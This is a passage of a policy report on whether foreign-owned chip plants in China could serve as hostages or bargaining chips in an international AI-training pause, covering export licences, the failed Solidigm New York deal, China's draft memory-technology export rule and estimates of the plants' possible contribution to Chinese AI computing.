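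The British chip designer Arm lost control of its Chinese business without any public order from Beijing. In 2018 it sold 51% of the unit to a group of Chinese investors. In June 2020 the unit's board voted to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, over an alleged conflict of interest, but he refused to leave. He was still the registered legal representative and held the company seal, the stamp that makes a document binding on a Chinese company. The deadlock lasted until April 2022, when Shenzhen authorities registered a new legal representative.

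A foreign owner can evidently lose control of a Chinese subsidiary for nearly two years while officials do very little. This happened to Arm even though its Chinese partners supported it. TSMC owns its Nanjing plant outright, so it would have no local shareholders to argue its case if a manager refused to leave, and during a pause the officials in charge of the company register might be slow to act.

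The dispute is a weaker test of the hostage view than Nexperia, though. It began inside the company, there is no sign that Beijing used it to get anything from another government, and the board won in the end. Wu could keep licensing designs the unit already had, whereas a rebel manager at Nanjing would need regular deliveries from TSMC's suppliers.

### Washington's hold on the same plants

The Korean fears of 2021 were about Washington as much as Beijing, and Washington has used its hold over the plants more openly than Beijing has. After the October 2022 export controls, KLA, one of SK Hynix's equipment makers, quickly halted sales and service for advanced fabs in China, according to The Diplomat (2025). South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reported that an SK Hynix executive said the same month that the company might sell its Chinese fab under extreme American pressure. The company then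 said it would do its best to keep its Chinese plants running stably. In its prospectus, SK Hynix now warns investors that failing to get American licences in time could materially harm its manufacturing in China.

When Washington revoked VEU status, *Intel, Samsung, and SK hynix hit by another abrupt US policy change* (Tom's Hardware) argued that the uncertainty would make the companies more likely to accept the Trump administration's demands. SK Hynix's offer of a New York plant in return for tools at Dalian fits that argument, though the deal fell through.

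This second threat could cancel out the first. If Seoul stayed out of a pause to protect Xi'an, Washington could let Samsung's licence lapse, and the plant would lose its American parts anyway. If Seoul expects that, protecting the plant is no longer a reason to stay out. But Seoul may not expect it, because Washington would be wrecking an ally's factory and cutting off memory that American customers buy.

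Beijing's leverage also depends on the plants working, because a threat to close a plant has little force once the plant is already running down for lack of parts. The coalition could therefore remove that leverage by giving up the plants first, and it could promise to compensate Samsung and SK Hynix for the loss. None of the pause proposals described earlier includes such a compensation scheme for foreign-owned fabs. Without one, the two companies would have a strong reason to lobby Seoul against joining the coalition.

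### Whether Beijing would carry out the threat

In September 2020 SK Hynix and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, until then a major customer of SK Hynix, to comply with a new American rule. Beijing could have closed their plants in China but did not, and seven months later TSMC's board approved the $2.9 billion that apparently went to Nanjing. This is probably the best evidence against the hostage view, since the rule was aimed at China's leading technology company. But a pause would require the two firms to go further, and Beijing now has more laws to use and stronger chipmakers of its own.

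Beijing's treatment of Micron suggests the same thing. When it restricted Micron's sales in May 2023, an analyst quoted by Weerasekara and Lin (2023) said it was careful to limit the harm to itself, and another thought it was counting on a switch to South Korean suppliers. If it were punishing those suppliers, it would have to rely on YMTC and CXMT instead. The threat becomes more believable as those two become able to replace more of the South Korean output.

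A seizure would also frighten other foreign investors, which Beijing seems to care about. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry insisted that it used its blacklist of "unreliable entities" against only a very small number of foreign firms. BISI's *What China's New Supply Chain Regulations Mean to Multinational Corporations* already predicts that the April 2026 rules will speed up foreign divestment. But slow customs clearance would alarm investors less than a takeover would, and Beijing might accept losing some investment if it believed that a pause would leave China permanently behind in AI.

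Moving production out of China wouldn't free Seoul from this kind of pressure, at least not soon. Oxford Analytica's *Washington has imposed limits and restrictions on South Korean chipmakers’ exports* predicts that the companies will shift production elsewhere over the long term and that this would probably upset Beijing, so the move itself could bring retaliation. China also supplied 47.5% of the rare earths that South Korea's chip industry used in 2024, according to ITIF's *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025). Beijing could cut those off even if Samsung and SK Hynix had no factories in China.

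## The view that the plants are a bargaining chip

Every December, the US government has to decide whether to keep letting American machines and parts reach the plants in Xi'an, Wuxi, Dalian and Nanjing. On the bargaining-chip view, the Chinese government cares about that decision, so a coalition enforcing a pause could promise to keep the plants supplied if China accepted limits on AI training, or stop supplying them if China refused.

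This would give the coalition an option between a diplomatic protest, which does China no harm, and a general chip embargo, which would hurt the coalition's own economies. The three memory plants hold around two fifths of China's memory capacity, and the coalition could supply them slightly more or less each year. None of the four plants makes AI processors, so the coalition could offer supplies without handing China the hardware a pause is meant to withhold.

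### What makes a bargaining chip usable

A government can use something as a bargaining chip only if it can hand it over or withhold it without anyone else's consent. No government has such control over these plants. Washington can block American parts, but it needs Tokyo and The Hague to block Japanese and Dutch ones, and Beijing controls the sites.

The other side must also value the bargaining chip more than what it would have to give up in return. That value is the difference the deal would make. If Beijing expects Washington to renew the licences anyway, it has no reason to make concessions for a renewal.

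Threats and offers both have to be believable. A threat to close Xi'an is hard to believe if closing it would mainly hurt Samsung.

Finally, the holder of a bargaining chip should be able to reverse any step it takes. If the coalition shut Wuxi and the engineers left, China would gain little by giving in afterwards. Rewards should be reversible too, but an etching machine stays in China once delivered. Spare parts and service visits are better for bargaining because the plant needs them every month.

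Several parties could try to use the plants, and not only against Beijing.

| Who holds the chip | Against whom | What they could give or withhold | What they might want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington | SK Hynix, Samsung and Seoul | Licences for American tools | Factories in the United States, or help with export controls |
| SK Hynix | Washington | A new NAND plant on American soil | Licences for Dalian |
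| Beijing | Seoul and Taipei | Undisturbed operation of the plants | A refusal to enforce a pause |
| The coalition | Beijing | Tools, parts and upgrades | Limits on AI training |

Only the first two have led to a real negotiation, over the empty building at Dalian.

### The offer of a New York plant for Dalian licences

In late August 2026 Richard Chin, co-chief executive of SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm, met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Solidigm wanted licences to install American tools in the unused space at Dalian. It was also planning to build two NAND plants in Marcy, in upstate New York, for about $45 billion, an investment that could eventually reach $100 billion. The $45 billion is five times what SK Hynix agreed to pay Intel for the Dalian factory and the drives business. The officials seemed excited about the project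 and eager to work things out, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne in November.

The company argued that it needed more output and better technology at Dalian to pay for Marcy and stay competitive. Nam (2026) points out in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that SK Hynix also had large investments to fund in Korea. But it was earning record profits, and in late October it pledged to return $75 billion to shareholders, so it probably had ways to pay for Marcy other than Dalian's profits.

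Solidigm's executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times in about two months and redrafted the licence applications several times with the department's help. In late October Kessler still held to the August 2025 policy against expansion and upgrades. SK Hynix replied that it would only fill an existing cleanroom, not build a new facility. Nam reports that Washington seemed to regard this as an expansion or upgrade anyway.

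The company also needed the Treasury to waive restrictions on outbound investment before it could buy tools for China. Treasury officials said they would wait to see what Commerce did. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, told Reuters that the deal ultimately depended on White House approval.

Commerce never formally refused the licences. On 4 December, while they were still pending, Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan. A spokesperson for the state's governor, Kathy Hochul, confirmed it and blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path". Solidigm also gave up its option to lease the land in Marcy, according to Ma, so it would have to secure a site again even if the licences were granted.

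### Other reasons the New York plan failed

One of Reuters' sources said that a slowdown in the NAND market also contributed. Prices fell in November after rising for about a year, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027. A factory in Marcy would have taken years to build, so one month of falling prices shouldn't have mattered much. The forecast matters more, because the second Dalian building would have started production in 2027 and its profits were supposed to help pay for Marcy.

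A federal investment tax credit was also due to expire at the end of 2026, which made each month of delay more expensive for Solidigm but not for the Commerce Department. In October SK Hynix shelved a plan to list Solidigm on an American stock exchange, a listing that could have raised money for the factory. The company cited market conditions, though South Korean authorities had raised concerns about the effect on its shareholders.

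The licences were probably the largest obstacle, since Solidigm had made the New York plan conditional on them. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have gone ahead in December if the US government had approved them. A company that has lost interest in a project has good reason to let people blame government delays.

### What the Dalian talks say about leverage between allies

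Washington controlled the licences, and SK Hynix badly wanted them and offered a lot in return. The licences should have been easy to trade, yet Washington did not get the New York factories and SK Hynix did not get the tools.

Divided control within the US government was part of the trouble. Lutnick wanted investment, Kessler was protecting a policy, the Treasury was waiting, and according to Miller only the White House could settle the matter. A coalition using the plants in talks with Beijing would have even more difficulty, because it would need agreement between governments as well as within them.

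Another possibility is that Washington didn't want to make the trade. If so, American threats are now somewhat more believable, because Beijing has seen the United States pass up $45 billion of factories rather than let an ally add 50,000 wafers a month in China. But calling this resolve would be an overstatement, because officials spent two months helping to redraft the applications and never gave an answer, and Washington has apparently tolerated newer technology inside the existing buildings.

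SK Hynix's New York investment gave it less bargaining power than it seemed to, because Washington thought it could also get factories by using tariffs. On the day Solidigm's withdrawal became public, President Trump threatened tariffs of up to 300% on companies that don't manufacture in the United States. Lee Min-hyung (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire* that a day earlier the US Trade Representative had published a finding that South Korea's memory industry was excessively concentrated and proposed considering duties of up to 25% on Korean goods. Chips are exempt from those proposed duties, according to Ma, but not from Trump's threat. Officials who expect tariffs to bring in factories have less reason to grant licences in exchange for them.

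The two sides bargained over expansion in Dalian, and the talks didn't test a threat to the plant that already runs there. Solidigm was negotiating a separate 2027 licence to keep that plant going, and there is no report that Washington made that licence depend on New York. Washington can still use the expansion as leverage, because the second building is empty and the request remains open.

### How Beijing used the quarrel

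Chinese state media began commenting on the dispute within hours. On 4 November, China Daily's *Restrictive policy destabilizes industry and supply chains* (2026) asked why a Korean company should commit billions of dollars to the United States if Washington could restrict its existing operations unpredictably. A Global Times commentary urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure and accused Washington of "putting its geopolitical objectives ahead of South Korean companies' commercial interests". After the New York plan collapsed, a Chinese analyst told the Global Times that China was a "cash flow engine" for the Korean firms.

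These appeals tend to come when Washington wants something from Seoul. In March 2024, South Korea was reportedly considering joining American-led restrictions on chipmaking equipment. China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, met SK Hynix's chief executive that month, and Global Times' *Additional investment in China crucial for S.Korean chipmakers* (2024) described the Chinese market as essential to the company. The newspaper also asked Seoul to make a "rational choice" about the restrictions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Mentioned, Requests 'Investment Expansion'*. In July 2026, Global Times' *Simply following US priorities risks S.Korea’s industrial interests* made a similar appeal after reports that American trade officials were pressing Seoul for more factories.

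The Chinese government takes a similar line to the editorials. Asia News Network's *South Korea’s Samsung, SK hynix brace for fallout* reports that Beijing denounced the 2025 revocation, and the Commerce Ministry argues that using export controls for narrow national interests destabilises the global chip industry. At least in public, Beijing treats the plants as ordinary businesses that Washington is harming.

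Beijing loses nothing by making the appeals. They could help it even if SK Hynix keeps obeying American law, by convincing more people in Seoul that cooperating with Washington isn't worthwhile. However, Beijing has little to offer in place of the missing licences. Chinese toolmakers can supply some of the machines for a NAND line, but SK Hynix spent months asking for American ones, which suggests it can't easily do without them.

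### China's draft rule on exporting memory technology

Beijing is also preparing its own licensing system, which could affect Samsung and SK Hynix. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists the design of three-dimensional flash memory among the restricted technologies, which companies could export only with a licence.

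The rule would cover wafer bonding, in which a chipmaker builds the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then joins the two. YMTC uses this method, and the Korean companies want something similar for their next generations of NAND. YMTC has reportedly negotiated patent licences with both, so the rule would let Beijing decide whether those deals could go ahead. *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, adds that the draft also covers designs above certain data speeds and storage densities. Officials would have 30 working days to decide on an application. The rule would restrict know-how, not finished chips or drives, so Samsung could still ship NAND out of Xi'an.

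The rule is not yet in force. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Downing (2026) still called it a draft on 7 December in *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing*. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer any of the listed technologies abroad, according to the official notice in Xinhua's *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The Commerce Ministry says the revision is routine and targets no country. It also promises near-automatic licences for some exports, including joint research that uses foreign resources, according to Xie and Huang (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*.

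Beijing could easily use the rule as a bargaining chip, because it could approve one patent deal and delay another without interfering with a factory. But the rule wouldn't give it much leverage, since a refusal would expose Samsung to patent claims or make it design around YMTC's method, but wouldn't stop production.

The draft could matter more for research done inside the plants. SK Hynix may ask Washington to let it develop chips of more than 300 layers at Dalian, partly to prepare for production in the United States. If Beijing treated the results as Chinese technology, the company might need an American licence to do the work and a Chinese licence to take the results out of China.

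### Seoul's position

The South Korean government seems to want the plants to keep running without having to choose a side. lambheart's *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck* calls this a hedging strategy and warns that inconsistent or poorly coordinated American controls could undermine Seoul's cooperation. When the annual licences arrived at the end of 2025, the Korean press treated them as a relief more than a victory. The Asia Business Daily headlined its report "Avoiding the Worst".

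After the first American waivers, South Korean and American working groups also began coordinating a "long-term exit strategy" for the plants in China, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund. Samsung and SK Hynix have raised their spending there, so there is little sign of an exit so far.

South Korea has leverage of its own. In January 2026 President Lee Jae Myung argued that American chip tariffs would mostly raise American prices, because Korean and Taiwanese firms hold 80–90% of key parts of the market (investingLive's *South Korea warns US chip tariffs would push up prices* (2026)). According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), South Korea sent just over a third of its outbound direct investment to the United States in 2024, and it was the leading source of American jobs created by reshoring and foreign investment between 2023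 and early 2025. The South Korean government doesn't appear to have publicly linked any of this to the plants.

In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, written two days before the New York plan collapsed, James Jungbok Lee (2026) argues that Washington is undermining its own goals. It wants chip factories at home and wants to keep advanced chipmaking out of China, but it puts the burden of both on the companies whose help it needs. Lee accepts that Beijing has its own reasons for encouraging Korean resentment, but thinks the Korean complaint deserves an answer.

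ITIF would put more of the burden on Seoul. It recommends that South Korea buy fewer raw materials from China, restrict some advanced technology exports there and align more closely with Washington. Over a decade this would leave Beijing with less leverage, but it doesn't help much with a pause that begins while the plants still make more than a third of SK Hynix's DRAM. SK Hynix would also reasonably ask who would pay for the move. On that narrower point, Lee has the better argument.

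### What the coalition could offer Beijing

The coalition's smallest offer would be to keep providing the parts, chemicals and service visits that the plants already get. Beijing gives nothing in return for these today, so the offer has value only if the coalition first puts them in doubt, which in practice means threatening to withhold them.

Upgrades would be a more genuine offer. The coalition could approve the next NAND generations at Xi'an and Dalian in return for, say, inspections of large Chinese data centres. It would want to be more careful with Wuxi, where a better DRAM process could eventually help China make HBM. The empty building at Dalian may be the best thing to offer. A plant there would bring jobs and more memory to China, and it would make storage rather than AI processors. Washington has so far held it back.

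Beijing would probably concede little for any of this. The competition regulator required SK Hynix to maintain output at Dalian, so officials evidently wanted its drives in 2021. But the profits of a larger Dalian plant would go to a Korean company that competes with YMTC. Given the choice, Beijing would probably ask for tools for YMTC and CXMT, or for Nvidia's processors, and treat upgrades at the Korean plants as a small extra. It seems unlikely to accept a cap on frontier training in exchange for SK Hynix's second building. It might accept something smaller, such as an additional inspection or an earlier date for declaring its AI chips.

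### What the coalition could threaten

Threats could also come in steps. Washington could refuse upgrades, then approve fewer replacement machines, then let a licence lapse. It could do all of this without help from its allies, though a complete cut-off would need cooperation from Japan and the Netherlands.

At every step, Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC would lose money before China lost anything, which makes the threat harder to believe. The threat also conflicts with what the coalition would need to tell Seoul. Washington might have to promise that the plants would be safe to get South Korea into a pause, but it would have to be willing to sacrifice them to put pressure on Beijing, and each government would hear what Washington told the other.

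The coalition could partly avoid this by guaranteeing Seoul the parts and repairs that keep existing lines running, unless Beijing seized a plant, and bargaining with Beijing only over upgrades and expansion. Seoul would then have less to fear from joining. But the threat to Beijing would be much milder, since a plant that can't upgrade still makes chips for years.

### Why an annual licence is easier to trade

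Unlike the old standing permission, an annual licence expires automatically, so Washington can make the next one depend on what China has done in the meantime. It can treat Xi'an differently from Wuxi, and it can restore permissions it withheld the year before. Because American law keeps the applications confidential, it could also make a concession without admitting it at home.

Yearly renewal would suit a pause that depends on regular checks. If inspectors reported in the autumn that China was keeping to the limits, BIS could approve the tools for the following year. One-year licences also fit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, because any licence in force when China gave notice would run out by the time China left.

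Washington and Beijing already exchange concessions with end dates. In the truce of autumn 2025, the United States suspended for a year its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China suspended part of a control on dual-use exports to the United States until 27 November 2026, according to the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) notice *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025).

The short term is also the licence's main weakness. Samsung's conversion at Xi'an runs to the end of 2027, and a new line at Dalian would take years to earn back its cost, so a one-year licence covers only a small part of either investment. A longer conditional licence, perhaps three years with a yearly review, would be worth more to the companies and to Beijing.

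Repeatedly using the plants as a bargaining chip would also weaken Washington's position. Each December that renewal looks uncertain, Samsung and SK Hynix have another reason to buy the Chinese etching machines they are testing, and Washington has less to bargain with once a plant has more Chinese machines.

### Whether a coalition divided over Dalian could hold together

If Washington and a Korean company couldn't agree on one building in three months, it's fair to doubt that they could enforce a pause together for years. A pause would require much more from South Korea, including limits on its HBM sales. The MIT Center for International Studies has published a more general argument that Washington can't slow China's AI development much without the allies that make memory and chipmaking machines. The strain extends beyond South Korea, as the Netherlands is lobbying against the MATCH Act.

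In 2023, when Beijing was considering restrictions on Micron, Washington reportedly asked Seoul to discourage Samsung and SK Hynix from selling more to China in Micron's place. Brookings' *How South Korea sees technology competition with China and export controls* reports that some commentators thought the United States was hurting South Korean business for its own ends. Korean companies have now heard versions of that request for three years, while also facing new US tariffs.

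On the other hand, enforcement fails when a member supplies China against the others' wishes, and nobody did that in the Dalian case. SK Hynix asked for permission, waited, and left the building without a working production line. It had also stopped selling to Huawei in 2020 under American rules. In August it broke ground on a $4 billion HBM packaging plant in Indiana, so the collapse of one project hasn't ended its investment in the United States. The Alliance for Securing Democracy argues that Washington can benefit from acting alone, because the 2022 controls pushed a reluctant Seoul into working groups on export policy.

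That record shows that Korean companies obey American rules when Washington can punish them for disobeying. It is less useful for predicting whether Seoul would help design a pause, share intelligence for it or defend it when Beijing retaliated, because those depend more on goodwill. Washington could improve its chances of getting that help by settling the plants' future with Seoul before it opened talks with Beijing. It could offer a multi-year supply guarantee, and possibly the Dalian licences, in return for a firm commitment on HBM. That would give the South Korean government a benefit to show its chipmakers for joining, which the New York talks never did.

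## How much the plants could add to AI computing in China

The more the four plants add to China's AI computing, the more a guarantee of their supplies would undermine the pause it was meant to secure. The leak and bargaining-chip views disagree about how much the plants add, and the amount differs from plant to plant.

### What an AI data centre needs

An AI data centre needs processors to do the arithmetic, HBM to supply them with data, and advanced packaging to connect the two through a thin layer of wiring called an interposer. The servers that hold these chips also need ordinary DRAM, and drives to store training data and saved copies of the model.

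As far as published evidence shows, none of the four plants makes finished HBM. Financial News (2026) lists no Chinese site among the places where the three big producers make it, which fits SK Hynix's use of Wuxi for general-purpose DRAM. SK Hynix makes HBM in Icheon and Cheongju, Samsung in Pyeongtaek and Cheonan, and Micron mainly in Taiwan, with more packaging coming in Singapore.

| What a data centre needs | Made at the four plants now? | Main Chinese suppliers |
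| --- | --- | --- |
| AI processors | No | SMIC, for Huawei and others |
| HBM | No | CXMT, and the smaller XMC |
| Advanced packaging | No | JCET, Tongfu and Huatian |
| Ordinary DRAM | Yes, at Wuxi | CXMT |
| Flash storage | Yes, at Xi'an and Dalian | YMTC |

According to TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, China's access to advanced logic, HBM and the best packaging is still severely limited. The four plants make none of these.

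### China's AI chip supply in 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100 processors. Nvidia's output for the year is equivalent to about 23 million H100s.

Memory limits Huawei more than anything else. Half of its 2026 chips (750,000) probably use a slower memory similar to the kind in phones. Another 430,000 use HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls in December 2024 or smuggled in during 2025, and 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026. Only 240,000 use HBM made in China. On these numbers, a third of Huawei's chips depend on foreign HBM, though Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures speculative.

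Processor dies are less scarce. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC can process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and calculates that Huawei needs at most 20,000 of those to make millions of AI dies a month. But SMIC is slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a Huawei chip takes eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months at TSMC.

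Legal imports seem to have added little. Earlier in 2026, shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China were stalled by regulatory uncertainty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "dropped to zero" there. China does have older chips. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China.

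H100-equivalents measure theoretical speed, which overstates how useful Huawei's chips are in practice. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia's chips.

### Storage from Xi'an and Dalian

Training a language model takes little storage. A text dataset of 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) fills roughly 60 terabytes, and a saved copy of a trillion-parameter model, with everything needed to resume training, fills about 15 more. The largest data-centre drives hold over 100 terabytes, so one could hold both. Data centres buy far more drives than this because they keep many copies, store video and serve millions of users. But a Chinese lab can buy drives from YMTC, and a shortage would raise its costs long before it reduced the size of the models it could train.

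High-bandwidth flash could change that. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, lists it among the ways China might get round its HBM shortage, but thinks all of them are "nowhere near adoption". If high-bandwidth flash did work, Xi'an and Dalian would matter much more in a pause that lasted many years.

### What turning Wuxi's DRAM into HBM would take

Wuxi matters more, because it makes DRAM. But nobody can take finished DDR5 chips off the line and stack them into HBM.

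To make HBM, the Wuxi plant would first have to switch to a different die. An HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die because it needs room for thousands of vertical connections and a much wider interface. SK Hynix and CXMT both have such designs, but each is made for its owner's process, and anyone else would have to adapt it. Wuxi's process is good enough. Zakaria thinks that even 1z DRAM, which Wuxi has mostly moved on from, is adequate for every generation up to HBM3. If SK Hynix stopped doing the EUV step in Korea, Wuxi's engineers could in principle return to 1z.

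The next step is to make the through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections. While the wafer is still in the fab, one machine etches holes 3 to 5 micrometres wide and up to about 100 micrometres deep, and others line the holes and fill them with copper. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that the industry now quotes HBM capacity as TSV capacity, because TSVs are the main addition to an ordinary DRAM wafer. A company has little reason to install many of these machines in a plant that makes general-purpose memory.

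The maker then thins the wafers to tens of micrometres, cuts them into dies and stacks the dies on a base die, which routes signals in and out. Samsung and Micron bond the dies one at a time, with heat, pressure and a film between them. SK Hynix heats the whole stack at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound, which carries heat away better than the film.

Testing matters at every stage because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of eight layers has a 97% chance of being sound, 78% of the stacks will work, but if the chance is 90%, only 43% will.

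China has, or can buy, most of the equipment. The Chinese toolmakers AMEC and Naura sell TSV etchers, and American rules don't cover the bonding machines, but Epoch AI lists the tools that line and fill the vias as controlled. Zakaria expects Chinese deposition tools to be adequate, although they cover only 5–10% of the country's needs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* describes more Chinese tools in development for assembling the stacks. Outsiders can't easily tell how well any of these work in mass production.

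Experience is harder to acquire. SK Hynix spent years developing its moulding compound with the Japanese supplier Namics, which sells it to no one else. CXMT is reportedly adopting SK Hynix's bonding method and would have to develop its own compound.

### How far CXMT's own HBM has come

CXMT started with HBM2 and reached mass production well before its 2026 target, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. Its progress on HBM3 has been slower. In January 2026, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* described Chinese producers as still at an early stage, and Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had delayed HBM3 to the second half of the year.

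CXMT has since started risk production of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, according to a report from The Information relayed in Notebookcheck's *China's CXMT makes important brakthrough to produce HBM3E memory chips*. Risk production means making early batches before the process is fully proven. CXMT could therefore be making trial HBM3E while still struggling to make HBM3 in volume. It is about two generations behind its Korean rivals, according to the same report.

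SemiAnalysis estimates, which Epoch AI uses in its model, put CXMT's HBM production at 5,000 wafer starts a month at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The 2026 figure is under 9% of CXMT's DRAM wafers, which implies a total of about 350,000 a month. If wafers were the only constraint on its HBM production, CXMT could switch tens of thousands more of them to HBM.

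CXMT's shortage must be somewhere else. It may lack TSV lines or be losing too many stacks to defects. TrendForce's *CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production at 12,800Mbps* (2026) relays a report that CXMT's capacity is fully booked through 2027, so it may also be reluctant to give up ordinary DRAM in a boom. Wuxi's wafers would help only with this last problem.

### What Wuxi could add later

Wafers could become the limit once CXMT can stack them reliably. In Epoch AI's model, Chinese-made HBM supports just under a million H100-equivalents from Huawei in 2028. This report's rough extension of that model, using the same yields and delays, suggests that a quarter of Wuxi's wafers would support about another million if all the HBM went to Huawei. That would roughly double Huawei's output from domestic HBM, but only from about 1% of Nvidia's to about 2%. The conversion to HBM would have to start well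 before 2028 to have this effect.

Wuxi could also add to China's HBM supply without making any HBM. Every wafer of DDR5 that SK Hynix sells in China meets demand that CXMT would otherwise have to meet, so CXMT can use more of its own wafers for HBM. No inspector at Wuxi would see anything unusual. The effect is probably small now, for the same reason that extra wafers don't help CXMT much.

Wuxi's output could also be used for the memory in Huawei's HBM-free chips, but China doesn't need Wuxi for this because CXMT can supply that memory from its own fabs. At 128 gigabytes each, 750,000 chips use 96 million gigabytes. By comparison, Apple's demand for memory in China is an estimated 600 million gigabytes, according to figures relayed by TrendForce.

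### An upper bound for Nanjing

No published estimate seems to treat Nanjing as a source of AI chips, so the estimate below is original to this report. It assumes that the plant uses its entire 16 and 12 nm line to make copies of Google's TPU v3, a 16 nm training chip from 2018. The wafer count comes from TrendForce's *TSMC Dismisses Nanjing Risks as VEU Expires* (2025).

| Input | Value |
| --- | --- |
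| Wafers a month at 16/12 nm | 20,000 |
| Usable dies per wafer | 60 |
| Chips a year | 14.4 million |
| Speed of one TPU v3 (16-bit arithmetic) | 123 trillion operations a second |
| Speed of one H100 (16-bit arithmetic) | 989 trillion operations a second |
| Ratio of the two speeds | 0.124 |
| **Result** | **About 1.8 million H100-equivalents a year** |

The TPU v3 die is a little under 700 square millimetres, so about 76 fit on a wafer. The calculation assumes that 60 of them are usable, a yield of nearly 80%, which is generous for such a large chip. It leaves out the 28 nm line, where an AI chip would be even slower.

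Even so, 1.8 million is twice Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 output and about 8% of Nvidia's. If China could get close to that number, it would be a serious leak.

### Why Nanjing would fall far short of that

A TPU v3 carries 32 gigabytes of HBM. A year's production at Nanjing would need 460 million gigabytes, or 20 times the Chinese-made HBM that Epoch AI expects to go into Huawei's chips in 2026. If China gave Nanjing all of that HBM, the plant could complete 720,000 chips, worth about 90,000 H100-equivalents. The same HBM in Huawei's own chips would provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Using it at Nanjing would therefore reduce China's AI computing while HBM is this scarce.

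Slower chips can use slower memory, so the HBM shortage isn't a complete barrier. Huawei's HBM-free chip moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory, more than the 0.9 that a TPU v3 needs. A chip redesigned to use ordinary DRAM also wouldn't need an interposer.

But Chinese designers could do the same thing better at SMIC. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with roughly 29 million for TSMC's 16 nm. Nanjing's 20,000 wafers therefore hold about as many transistors as 5,000 of SMIC's, and SMIC has capacity for 60,000 a month at 7 nm and below. Nanjing's older process has much better yields, which closes some of the gap.

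Matching H100s with these chips would also take more power. A TPU v3 draws up to 450 watts, so the eight needed to match one H100 would draw about 3,600 watts, compared with 700 for the H100. A year's output of the chips would need around 6.5 gigawatts before cooling. Training on them would also be harder, because a run would need eight times as many chips, and chips in a large cluster spend more time idle while data moves between them. A lab with plenty of electricity might accept these drawbacks, but only if it couldn't get better chips.

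China would also need a chip design to manufacture. Google has no reason to hand over the design of its TPU v3, and a design made for SMIC's process won't work on TSMC's. Chinese engineers could design a new chip and write software for it, but that would take up much of a short pause. To assemble 14 million processors a year, China would have to make nearly ten times as many as Huawei does now.

In the first year or two of a pause, the Nanjing plant would realistically add almost no AI computing in China. It could add more in a longer pause if China ran short of SMIC wafers and the plant was still working.

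Nanjing might be more useful for making the base dies in HBM. Memory makers until recently built these on a DRAM process, but around HBM4 they are moving to logic processes. The best versions use 5 nm or finer, but Zakaria notes that 12 nm base dies also exist and expects CXMT to be able to make a basic HBM4 with them. Nanjing has a 12 nm process. Each stack uses one base die and 8 to 16 memory dies, so one wafer of base dies from Nanjing could serve about ten wafers of memory dies from CXMT. CXMT isn't making HBM4 yet, and SMIC might well supply the base dies when it does.

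### The US rule on 16 nm chips

As long as TSMC controls the plant, it also has to follow an American rule for foundries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presumes that any logic chip made at 16/14 nm or below is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption does not cover the plant's 28 nm line. It applies to deliveries within a country as well as exports, including shipments from the Nanjing plant to a customer in Shanghai.

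As published in January 2025, the rule gives a foundry three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is on an approved list, or qualifies for temporary authorised status. Companies with headquarters in China can do neither.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company approved by BIS packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

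For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. A Chinese designer can use only the two packaging routes.

BIS estimates the transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the transistor density of the process. A die the size of a TPU v3, made at 16 nm, would have about 20 billion transistors by this method. A Chinese company could therefore probably order such a chip from Nanjing legally if it met the other controls on AI chips and sent the dies to an approved packager. Putting two of these dies in one package would exceed the limit. The rule would be better at exposing a large order than at preventing one, because TSMC and the packager would both know about it.

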